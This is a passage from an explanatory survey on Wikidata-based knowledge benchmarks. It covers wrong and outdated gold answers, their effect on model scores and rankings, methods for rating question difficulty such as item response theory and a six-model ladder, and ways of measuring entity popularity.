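| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | disputed territory |
| Director of a film | 67–100% | several films share a title |
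| Founder of an organization | 75% | an organization instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | the foundry instead of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the original story |
| Headquarters | 25% | the company has moved |

The order makes sense, because rivers rarely change course, while a company's move doesn't update its Wikidata entry unless an editor notices. But the table is based on only about 120 web checks. If Li had spread them evenly, each type would have had about 12. With that many checks, three confirmed headquarters would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 53%, and even 12 confirmed rivers would be compatible with a true rate of 80%.

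There is also reason for some caution about the paper as a whole. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized an earlier version as hastily written, with inconsistent code that Li had produced largely with an AI coding tool. Li revised the scoring in response. The examples of wrong facts are easy to check and don't depend on that code, but the rates come from one researcher's records.

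Using only the most reliable types of fact would narrow what a benchmark covers. Before the audit, every Wikidata question in Li's two hardest tiers was about a founding year. That kept the error rate low, but a test of obscure knowledge shouldn't consist entirely of dates. Li replaced about half of these questions with ones about subjects such as rivers, films and sculptures, which had to be checked much more carefully.

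The corrections also showed that a wrong gold answer can make a question look difficult. Li had placed questions in the hardest tier when none of the reference models gave the stored answer. Once Li corrected the answers, the questions dropped two tiers, because some of the models had been right. Builders who select hard questions by keeping those that every model fails will therefore also collect questions with wrong gold answers.

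### How correct answers go out of date

Some gold answers are right at first and become wrong later. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this in five widely used benchmarks in *When Benchmarks Age*. One of them, SelfAware, still gives China as the most populous country, although India now has more people. The benchmarks contain questions that people wrote or typed into a search engine, but answers to questions generated from templates go out of date in the same way.

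The study first used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers, and GPT-4o-mini or a similar model extracted them from the results. Finally, a language model compared the current answers with the gold answers and with the responses of eight language models.

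Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated gold answers. Most questions aren't time-sensitive, however. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of outdated answers in each benchmark as a whole, in the last column:

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated among these | Outdated among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
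| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The share of outdated answers depends more on a benchmark's subject matter than on its age. TriviaQA is the oldest of the five but has the smallest share, because trivia questions are mostly about settled facts. Answers in a benchmark built from Wikidata relations such as "head of government" or "employer" would go out of date much faster than answers about birthplaces, unless the questions included dates.

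These figures are probably too high. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found only 89.5% of them accurate, and each wrong "current" answer can make a good gold answer look outdated. If the other 10.5% were wrong and never matched the gold answer, about 15% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions would have outdated answers, rather than 24%. The 64% figure for BoolQ is even harder to believe. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the recorded ones only about half the time, and something probably went wrong in the comparison.

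### Losing marks for being right

Outdated gold answers lower scores most for models that have learned the new answers. Jiang and colleagues found that, across the eight models and five benchmarks, models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. On TruthfulQA, the rate was 23.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 8.1% for Llama-3-8B, which lowered their scores on the whole benchmark by 4.5 and 1.6 points. The outdated answers therefore shifted the comparison between the two models by about three points in Llama-3-8B's favor.

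Jiang and colleagues conclude that newer models lose more marks because of outdated gold answers. Their results fit a slightly different explanation: models with more up-to-date knowledge lose more marks. Llama-3.2-3B came out in September 2024, over a year after Llama-2-7B, but lost fewer marks this way on all five benchmarks. It is a small model and gave fewer current answers than Llama-2-7B on four of them.

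The figures for GPT-4o-mini may also be inflated, because the same model helped to extract the current answers that the study used as its standard. On Natural Questions, the gold answer was outdated for 24.19% of the time-sensitive questions, and GPT-4o-mini was supposedly marked wrong for giving a current answer on 24.06%. For both figures to be right, it must have given the current answer to almost every outdated question, yet it did so for only 37% of all the time-sensitive questions. More likely, the language model that compared the answers was inconsistent. For example, it may have judged a response to be equal to the current answer but different from a gold answer with the same meaning.

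Outdated gold answers can also raise a score, because a model that correctly reads an equally old passage gets credit for an outdated answer. Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage that may be as old as the gold answer. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with the current facts was 2.7 points higher than its agreement with the gold answers, but with the passages, its agreement with the gold answers was 12.2 points higher. A system that searches an old copy of a knowledge base can get credit for outdated answers in the same way.

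### Snapshots, dates and regeneration

One way to keep gold answers from going out of date is to publish a fixed copy of the knowledge base with the questions. The answers remain correct for that copy, and anyone can repeat an experiment exactly. This works for systems that query the copy, as with CronQuestions, but a closed-book model has no access to it and can't tell from "Who is the president of Peru?" that the expected answer is the president in 2013. The copy also preserves every error, even those that editors later correct in Wikidata.

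Putting dates in the questions works for closed-book models too. The annotators of ListQA avoided questions such as "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" and wrote "Which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024?" Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that this is especially important for lists, because one change makes the whole answer wrong. If each entry has a 2% chance of changing in a year, a list of five has almost a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5). A date doesn't help if the answer was wrong from the start, and later research can still change the answer for a past year, such as the death toll of a war.

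The third option is to regenerate the test from live data, either by rerunning stored queries or by writing new questions about facts that have recently changed. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata, writes questions about the new or updated facts, and uses SPARQL to check that each question has only one answer. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) also compares copies of Wikidata, and produced 506,035 questions and answers from those made between February and July 2024. *DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) compares versions of Wikipedia's infoboxes, the summary panels beside many articles, and updates its benchmark periodically.

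Some differences between an older and a newer copy of Wikidata are corrections rather than changes in the world. For example, an editor might correct the founding year of Makran Medical College from 2015 to 2017. The corrected year can still make a good question, as long as the benchmark doesn't present it as news. Vandalism and mistaken edits also show up as changes, and checking the answers against the newer copy won't catch them. Dates would help to separate recent events from late corrections, but they were available for only 10,409 of WikiBigEdit's questions, or about 2%.

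New questions also make scores hard to compare over time. If a model scores 60% on the March version and its successor scores 65% on the June version, the June questions may just be easier. Testing both models on both versions solves this, if the older model is still available.

*HoH* (2025), a benchmark for systems that search documents, keeps old answers and marks them as outdated when it adds new ones. A grader can then distinguish a model that gives an outdated answer from one that gives an answer that was never right. Wikidata makes this easy for facts with dates, since an entry usually still lists earlier values, such as the previous officeholder. For a benchmark meant to last for years, putting explicit dates in the questions is the best choice because the questions stay comparable, although they can't test current knowledge.

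### How wrong answers affect scores and rankings

Suppose a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong. A model gives the right answer to a share *a* of the questions with sound gold answers, and it matches a share *m* of the wrong ones. Its score is then

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

A model that is always right has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, that model scores 95%, and a model that scores 98% must be reproducing some of the errors. The limit is less strict when gold answers are incomplete, because a model that can produce all the right answers may happen to give the one on the list.

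Wrong gold answers can also put two strong models in the wrong order. Suppose 5% of the gold answers are out of date, and on the remaining questions model A is correct 96% of the time and model B 94%. Model A gives current answers, so it matches none of the outdated ones, while model B has older knowledge and matches half of them. Model B then scores 91.8% overall and model A 91.2%.

- Model A scores 0.95 × 96% = 91.2%.
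- Model B scores 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 50% = 91.8%.

The worse model wins. For this to happen when the true gap is two percentage points, B must match more of the wrong answers than A by at least 2(1 − *e*)/*e* points:

| Share of wrong gold answers | Extra matches B needs to draw level |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (the rate found in ListQA) | impossible |
| 3.7% (KGQAGen-10k) | 52 points |
| 5% | 38 points |
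| 20% | 8 points |
| 48% (WebQSP) | 2 points |

With an error rate like ListQA's, this effect can't cancel a two-point lead, though the lead could still be due to chance. On WebQSP, a tiny difference in how often two systems reproduce wrong answers is enough to cancel it. Systems trained on WebQSP's training questions may well differ in this way, because they can learn patterns in its answers, including recurring errors.

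*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* tested reward models, which rate other models' answers during training, and found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The paper suggests that the model's developers may have trained it on the benchmark or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The audit estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then flags suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A benchmark builder with thousands of questions could use such a method to decide which ones people should check first.

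How much rankings change varies. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a difficult set of images. When either the old or the corrected labels counted as correct, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors had been on images with no correct label. Under stricter scoring, the top ten models moved by at most two places. *BenchMarker* (2026) removed badly written multiple-choice questions and found that the rankings of ten language models shifted by up to two places. Removing the same number at random had less effect.

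The rankings changed much more in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), which covers systems that translate questions into database queries, a task close to querying Wikidata. The ranking on corrected questions correlated only weakly with the original one. By contrast, when Li removed 89 of the 1,400 questions in Incompressible Knowledge Probes, mostly ones flawed by shared names, the size estimates for leading models changed by less than 5%. Those models' scores vary widely, so a few bad questions matter less than they would between systems with nearly equal scores.

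## How is the difficulty of a generated question rated?

A difficulty rating helps a researcher tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from hard questions. Benchmark builders use "difficulty" to mean how many steps an answer takes, how obscure the facts are, or how often people or models get the question wrong. A program can count the steps from the query and estimate obscurity from page views, but builders can measure the error rate only after people or models have answered the question.

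These measures often disagree. "In which country is Tim Berners-Lee's birthplace?" takes two hops, but anyone who knows that he is British will probably get it right. "In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located?" takes one hop, but none of the six language models Li used to rate it correctly answered Canada. Some ComplexTempQA questions count as hard even though they include both numbers the solver has to compare.

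### ComplexTempQA's easy and hard labels

Gruber and colleagues label each of their 100 million questions easy or hard with a two-part rule:

1. Counting questions, multi-hop questions and questions about unnamed events are always hard.
2. Any other question is easy only if every entity and event in it has enough page views on the English Wikipedia. If even one falls below the threshold, the question is hard.

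Under this rule, "When was the death of Diana, Princess of Wales?" is easy and "When was the Purley station rail crash?" is hard. The paper shows the thresholds as lines on graphs, without numbers, so readers can't reproduce the labels exactly from the text.

The first part of the rule determines few labels, because counting, multi-hop and unnamed-event questions make up less than 9% of the dataset by the paper's counts. For all other questions, the label depends only on page views. The rating therefore mostly measures obscurity, and its accuracy depends on how well page views measure fame.

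The second part also makes comparison questions hard far more often than questions about a single thing. If a share *p* of the entities are well known and the program picks them at random, a pair is easy with probability *p*² and a group of three with probability *p*³:

| Well-known entities | Easy questions about one | Easy pairs | Easy groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
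| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |

When half of the entities are well known, only a quarter of the pairs are easy. Two thirds of the hard pairs still contain one well-known entity, so "hard" covers questions that compare two obscure films as well as those that compare an obscure film with a famous one. Easy and hard questions also contain different mixtures of question types, so a difference in a model's scores may partly reflect question type unless a researcher compares the scores separately for each type.

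The rule also ignores how close the two dates are. The chemical attack on Halabja took place in 1988 and John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane crash in 1999, so a model can put them in order with only a rough idea of the dates. To order two events from the same month, it would need to know both exact dates. The rule gives both questions the same label if the events are equally well known.

### What the volunteers' ratings can show

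The 11 volunteers who judged the readability of 450 ComplexTempQA questions also rated how easy the questions were to answer, first from memory and then after a web search. Both times, they found the questions labeled hard more difficult. Counting questions remained the most difficult after the search, because people usually have to work out the total from several pages.

This supports the labels in general, but it doesn't show that the page-view threshold works. The question types were equally represented, so about 150 questions were counting questions, which are always hard. These could have produced the difference even if page views had no effect. A fairer test would compare well-known and little-known subjects within one question type. The volunteers also rated how easy the questions felt, which isn't the same as answering them correctly.

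Gruber and colleagues tested ten language models on 12,000 questions, but the 2024 paper breaks the scores down by question type and not by the easy and hard labels. Even the order of the types depends on how the answers are marked. These are the results for Mixtral, one of the models:

| Type | Share of the gold answer's words found in the response | Responses containing the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
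| Attribute | 75.8% | 97.3% |
| Comparison | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Counting | 27.4% | 90.1% |

Counting questions are the hardest by the first measure but easier than comparisons by the second, probably because the gold answer to a counting question is often a single digit. If the gold answer is 1, a program that looks for matching characters gives credit to a response that mentions the year 1987. Marking errors like this make the error rate a less reliable measure of difficulty.

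### Learning difficulty from a quiz show

A program can also learn which features make a question hard, given enough questions of known difficulty. In *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs*, Seyler, Yahya and Berberich (2016) took such questions from *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are worth $200 to $1,000. These values track difficulty fairly well. Of the $200 clues, 4.5% went unanswered, and the share rose with clue value to 25.7% for the $1,000 clues.

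Seyler and colleagues kept 500 clues that YAGO, a knowledge base built largely from Wikipedia, could answer, and had crowdworkers confirm the match. They then calculated several features of each question, mainly of these kinds:

- Salience is how often other Wikipedia articles link to an entity, as a share of all such links. It stands in for fame.
- Coherence is how closely two entities are connected. It is the number of articles that link to both, divided by the number that link to at least one. If 1,000 articles link to one entity, 500 to the other and 100 to both, the coherence is 100/1,400, or about 0.07.
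- Type records whether an entity is a person, a place, an organization or something else. Places get a lot of links, so without this feature the program would call almost every question that mentions one easy.

Coherence is meant to deal with obscure facts about famous people. For example, few people would think of Barack Obama on reading "This president from Illinois won a Grammy". Far more articles link to both Obama and the White House than to both Obama and the Grammy Awards, so a clue about the Grammy should be rated harder.

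The program combines the features by logistic regression. It multiplies each feature *x* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(easy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

A question counts as easy if the probability is above 0.5. On clues held out from training, the program chose the right label 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With salience alone, it was right 62.2% of the time. Removing coherence from the full set lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500, so the experiment gives almost no evidence that coherence helps.

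People did no better than the program. Three evaluators labelled 200 of the clues, half worth $200 and half $1,000, and their majority vote matched the show's values 62.5% of the time. They often disagreed with one another. The result shows that a few people's opinions are a poor substitute for error rates, even when the questions come from opposite ends of the scale. It doesn't support Seyler and colleagues' suggestion that the program beats people, because the margin of error with 200 clues is about seven points.

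Ranking questions by difficulty is easier than labelling them. In another experiment, 13 people ranked sets of three questions, where all three questions in a set had the same answer. The average Kendall's tau between their rankings and the program's was 0.563, where −1 means the reverse order and 1 means the same order. If there were no ties, the program and a typical person agreed on about 78% of pairs. A builder who wants to make a question about Obama harder can use such a ranking, even if the program can't reliably label the question as hard.

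Seyler and colleagues want to test knowledge of facts rather than language, so they calculate difficulty from the query, before a template turns it into English. The rating therefore doesn't reflect anything that makes the finished sentence confusing.

### When the wrong options matter

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question also depends on the wrong options, known as distractors. Seyler and colleagues rate a distractor by asking their program how easy the question would be if the distractor were the answer. The closer this probability is to the one for the real answer, the more confusing they consider the distractor:

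confusability = 1 − |P(easy, real answer) − P(easy, distractor)|

If the real answer has a probability of 0.8, a distractor with 0.7 has a confusability of 0.9, and one with 0.2 has a confusability of 0.4. An easy question becomes hard if any distractor's confusability is above 0.5. Crowdworkers agreed with the program about which of two distractors was more confusing in 76% of 400 questions. Seyler and colleagues picked these 400 from 10,000 because their two distractors differed most, so agreement on ordinary questions is probably lower.

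*Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs* (Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya, 2026) measured difficulty directly instead of relying on a quiz show's prices. GPT-4o extracted a small knowledge base from Wikipedia's 100 most popular articles and wrote 156 questions about its 40 best-connected entities. About 38 people answered each question, and its difficulty was the share who got it wrong, which averaged 34% across the questions.

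They then calculated nine signals for each question, from which a program could predict the error rate:

| Signal | Calculation | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 for two hops, 0 for one | harder |
| Extra triple | 1 if the question uses an additional fact for context | unclear |
| Distractor depth | average number of hops from the answer to the distractors | easier |
| Node similarity | average similarity between the answer's and the distractors' positions in the knowledge base | harder |
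| Text similarity | average similarity of the distractors to the question, divided by the answer's similarity to it | harder |
| Degree centrality | average number of links of the entities used | easier |
| Readability | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word) | easier |
| Options above the largest gap | number of options before the biggest drop in similarity to the question | unclear |
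| Added fact | 1 if the model put in something the stored facts don't support | harder |

The similarity signals compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or the position of an entity. Suppose the right answer has a similarity of 0.60 to the question and the distractors have 0.54, 0.48 and 0.30. The distractors average 0.44, so the text similarity signal is 0.44/0.60, or 0.73. Sorting the four options from most to least similar gives gaps of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.18. The largest gap comes after the third option, so the gap signal is 3, meaning that three options fit the question about equally well and only one is easy to rule out.

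Şakiroğlu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the signals and got the best predictions from XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. They report that the estimates align with people's perceptions. However, they trained on 80% of the questions and tested on only about 31, so there is little evidence for any exact figure. The measured difficulties are also imprecise. With 38 answers, an error rate of 34% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so even a prediction that matched the true rate would often differ from the measured one.

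Guessing also makes a question look easier than it is. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, an error rate of 34% would mean that about 45% of people didn't know it.

### Item response theory

An error rate describes the people or models who took the test as much as the question. If a builder tests only the strongest models, every question looks easy. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two by estimating an ability *θ* for each test-taker and a difficulty *b* for each question. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

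P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

This is the same curve as in logistic regression. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% when it is one unit lower. Here are two models and three questions:

| Question | Difficulty *b* | Model A (*θ* = 2) | Model B (*θ* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 95% | 73% |
| Medium | 1 | 73% | 27% |
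| Hard | 3 | 27% | 5% |

About three in ten models like A would miss the medium question, as would about seven in ten like B. The error rates differ, but *b* is 1 in both cases. In practice, a program takes a table of right and wrong answers and finds the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. Only the differences between these values matter, so the researcher has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

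A common extension adds two more numbers to each question:

P(right) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

The guessing rate *c* is the chance that a model with no knowledge answers correctly. For the yes-or-no comparisons in ComplexTempQA, *c* would be about 0.5, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty would be right 75% of the time. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. If the gold answer is wrong, *a* can be negative, because stronger models are more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The audit in the previous section that used this theory relied on such patterns to find mislabelled questions.

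The method needs many test-takers. If *n* models all have an ability close to a question's difficulty, *b*, the standard error of *b* is about 2/√*n*, and it is larger if their abilities are further away. With six models, the standard error is at least 0.8, which is enough to confuse a question that half of such models answer correctly with one that 69% answer correctly. With 170 models, it could be as low as 0.15. Stanford AIMS's data page *IKP* has the individual answers of 170 test-takers to all 1,400 of Li's questions.

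A single ability number also leaves out differences between models. Two models with the same score may know different subjects, and some decline to answer when others would guess. On one of Li's harder groups of questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% of the time. Li counts a refusal as no better than a wrong answer, so a question can look difficult because models declined to guess.

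### A ladder of six models

Li rates the questions in Incompressible Knowledge Probes with a simpler method that needs only six models, ranked from weakest to strongest. If the fourth model answers a question correctly and the third doesn't, the question goes into tier 4. Questions that no model answers correctly go into tier 7. Each tier has 200 questions. The last column shows how many points models gain in each tier for every tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

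| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Parameters | Sample question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | 29.7 |
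| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | | In what country is Tadekho Hill? | 2.2 |

The gains are largest in the middle tiers, as item response theory would predict for the range of models Li used. Nearly all models can answer the easiest questions and few can answer the hardest, so neither group does much to distinguish a medium-sized model from a large one. The third tier alone ranks the models almost exactly as the whole test does.

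A weakness of the method is that a question's tier can depend on one model's answer. The question about the date of the Battle of Hastings is in the same tier as one about the founding year of Hunan Normal University, although 1066 is one of the best-known dates in English history. By Li's rule, Qwen 2.5 7B must have got the Hastings question wrong, and that one answer determined its tier, whether or not similar models would have made the same mistake.

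Li later tested 201 models, and the results showed that some of the labels were clearly wrong. For each of nine tier 7 questions, more than a quarter of the models answered correctly. One of the nine was about the computer scientist Ivan Beschastnikh, and 64% of the models got it right, although all six models on the ladder had failed it. Li says these nine questions belong in lower tiers.

### Dropping the questions that break the order

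Some questions don't fit on the ladder because a weaker model gets them right and a stronger one gets them wrong. Li dropped these, about 15% of the candidates, as probably ambiguous. But a sound question can also produce this pattern by chance. Suppose the six models have a 5%, 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 95% chance of correctly answering a certain kind of sound question. If these chances are independent, the results will fit the ladder only about 70% of the time, and Li's rule would drop the other 30% of these questions.

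Surviving questions can still end up in the wrong tier. In this example, they most naturally belong in tier 4, because the fourth model is the first with a better than even chance, but only 51% would land there. Another 44% would land in tier 3 or 5, and the rest further away. The tiers are therefore useful for comparing groups of questions but unreliable for single questions.

A stronger model may fail where a weaker one succeeds because it is more likely to refuse or has learned less about some subject. Five of the six models on the ladder come from Chinese companies, and the strongest comes from Google. If Kimi K2.5 correctly answers a question about a Chinese town and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't, the question is removed. Removing such questions makes knowledge look more like a single scale than it is.

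The rule also guarantees that the ladder's models score in the expected order. Among the remaining questions, the first model answers only tier 1 correctly, the second answers tiers 1 and 2, and so on. With tiers of equal size, their scores must be 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7, apart from partial credit and any answers that change when Li reruns the test. A straight line through the scores of the five models of known size rises by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 15.9 for Li's line through 93 models. The equal tiers and the choice of ladder models may therefore explain part of Li's slope.

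They don't explain all of the order. If six models answered yes-or-no questions at random, only 7 of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers would fit the ladder, and the rule would drop 89% of the questions. Li dropped about 15%, so the models were already mostly in order. Scores also rise with size among the many models outside the ladder, which the rule doesn't force into order.

Li acknowledges that the ladder's models have an unfair advantage in the tiers they define. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 90% in tier 6, while the best model from another company scores 72%, so Li leaves the newer Gemini models out of the size estimates. Li also refitted the line with each model left out in turn, and the fit hardly changed. But this doesn't correct for how the questions were selected, because the questions stay the same. A better check would be to give the dropped questions to the 195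 models outside the ladder. If larger models did better on those too, dropping questions couldn't have created the relationship between size and score.

The rule doesn't reliably filter out ambiguous questions either. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions that had passed the rule as ambiguous or wrong, mainly in the hard tiers. These include about a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, where two or more researchers share a name. If every model fails such a question, the answers are in perfect order and the question goes into tier 7.

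### Corrections change the rating

A difficulty rating based on answers is valid only for the gold answer and wording the models were tested on. The questions that dropped two tiers after Li corrected their gold answers are an example. All five moved from tier 7 to tier 5, so by the ladder's rule, both Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro must have matched the corrected answers. (Li gives the number of corrected answers as four elsewhere in the paper.)

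Clearer wording had a similar effect. When Li added details to clear up ambiguous names in the tier 7 candidates and retested them, about 65% stayed in tier 7, about 30% moved to tier 5, and about 5% no longer fitted the ladder. Questions therefore need retesting after any change, even if the query behind them is the same.

### Which ratings last

The question and the structure of the knowledge base determine the number of hops, so it stays the same for every new model if neither changes. It still describes the query correctly, but it may stop predicting failure, because a newer model may have learned the final answer directly and not need the intermediate step.

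Page views change with the news. A popular series about the Purley rail crash, for example, could quickly make it well known. ComplexTempQA's metadata contains the final difficulty label but not the number of views, so anyone who wants a different threshold or more recent figures has to collect the views again. A builder can avoid this by storing the count and its date with each question.

Ratings learned from people apply to people like those who gave the answers. Quiz-show contestants and the volunteers who answered Şakiroğlu and colleagues' questions may struggle with facts that any current language model can recall, and models may struggle with facts that those people know. A builder can still use the same features for models, but has to relearn the weights from models' answers. Şakiroğlu and colleagues also rescale each of the nine signals so that the lowest value in their set is 0 and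 the highest is 1. If a builder adds an unusually long or obscure question and rescales, the values for all the other questions change, and their ratings may change too.

Difficulties from item response theory are the easiest to reuse. A program can estimate a new model's ability from its answers to the old questions without changing any question's difficulty, *b*. The researcher should still check whether the model's errors fit the old difficulties. If it answers many hard questions correctly but misses easy ones, the questions may have been in its training data, or its knowledge may differ from that of the older models. Adding new questions to the same scale requires some models that have answered both the old and the new ones.

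Li's tiers also work for new models, since the labels don't change when another model is tested, but stronger models have to be added to the ladder as models improve. Tier 7 contains every question that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, from those the next model will answer correctly to those with no correct answer on file, and the best models in Li's test already answered 22–28% of the tier correctly. A stronger model on the ladder would divide it. Adding new questions to the existing tiers requires the original six models. Anyone can keep a copy of the five smaller ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is available only for as long as Google offers it.

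## How does the fame of entities change what is measured?

Language models answer questions about famous entities more accurately than questions about obscure ones, and most entities in Wikidata are obscure. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how famous the chosen entities are. The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks built from the same relations and templates if the entities in one are more famous.

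Researchers call an entity's fame its popularity and estimate it from counts. The usual counts often disagree, so the choice of count affects which questions are classified as about long-tail entities, the many entities that few people read or write about.

### What the measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | visits to the entity's Wikipedia article | readers' interest |
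| Links | Wikipedia articles that link to the entity's article | how often editors refer to it |
| Stored facts | Wikidata facts about the entity, or facts that point to it | contributors' work |
| Training-text count | mentions of its names in the text a model learned from | what the model had a chance to learn |

The training-text count is closest to the cause, but most companies keep their training text secret, so researchers often study OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, Ai2, also publishes the training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection behind the earlier OLMo models, for every name of each entity in a large extract from Wikidata. About two thirds of the entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

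Such a search counts every match for a name, whichever entity it refers to, so the count for Paris, the capital of France, also includes Paris in Texas and Paris Hilton. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) first used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous alternative names, such as "us" for the United States, but an entity's main name can also be ambiguous.

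Page views follow the news, so a recent event can outrank a much deadlier one. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) ranked natural disasters by their English page views in 2024. Hurricane Beryl, which struck that year, is in the top group with the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD. The 1977 Vrancea earthquake, which killed about 1,500 people in Romania, is in the bottom group.

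The number of stored facts is the easiest measure to get, because Wikidata keeps the total for each entry. This query returns it for every river, along with the number of linked pages on Wikipedia and its sister projects:

```
SELECT ?river ?facts ?pages WHERE {
  ?river wdt:P31 wd:Q4022 ;          # instance of: river
         wikibase:statements ?facts ;  # number of stored facts
         wikibase:sitelinks ?pages .   # number of linked pages
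}
```

A river can have many stored facts just because someone imported a geographical database, so a large number of facts doesn't always mean that people care about the river.

### How far the measures agree

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this correlation for three measures on the same entities. The table combines these results with those for OLMo's training text.

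| Measures compared | Entities | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts and mentions in Dolma | large Wikidata extract | 0.26 |
| Facts pointing to the entity and mentions in Wikipedia | 35,868 | 0.31 |
| Facts pointing to the entity and page views | 35,868 | 0.24 |
| Page views and mentions in Wikipedia | 35,868 | 0.35 |
| Page views and mentions in OLMo's training text | 2,000 | 0.76 |
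| The same, rare entities only | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| The same, common entities only | 1,000 | 0.41 |

Wikidata and Dolma agree only weakly on how popular an entity is. He and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.29 between the logarithms of the two counts. This correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If both counts follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, an entity in the less popular half by Wikidata's count has about a 59% chance of being in the less popular half by Dolma's, compared with 50% if the counts were unrelated. Ambiguous names probably account for some of the disagreement.

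The much higher correlation for page views, 0.76, comes from an unusual sample. Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities of each of five kinds, such as people and products, and kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Two otherwise random rankings that agreed on which half each entity belongs to would have a correlation of 0.75. Page views can therefore distinguish very rare entities from very common ones, but they are little help in ranking the rare ones. For people and places in the rare group, the correlation was practically zero.

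An entity can appear in many facts but rarely in text. In the data from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, at least 15 facts point to each of ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language, but each name occurs only once in the 200,000 Wikipedia articles they searched. A language model suggested the facts and a program then checked them against Wikidata, so the fact counts also depend on what the model suggested.

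Agreement between measures of fame also varies with the subject. For rivers, Braslavski and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between English page views, edits and incoming links. English and Chinese page views had a correlation of about 0.6 for rivers and car models, but only 0.16 for disasters, some of which may be well known in China even if they are obscure to English readers.

The best measure of fame depends on the purpose of the study. Page views suit a study of what readers want to know, and counts of an entity's mentions in training text suit a study of why a model fails. Counting the facts stored about an entity is convenient, but a low count may only mean that nobody has filled in the entry.

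### Lower accuracy on rarer entities

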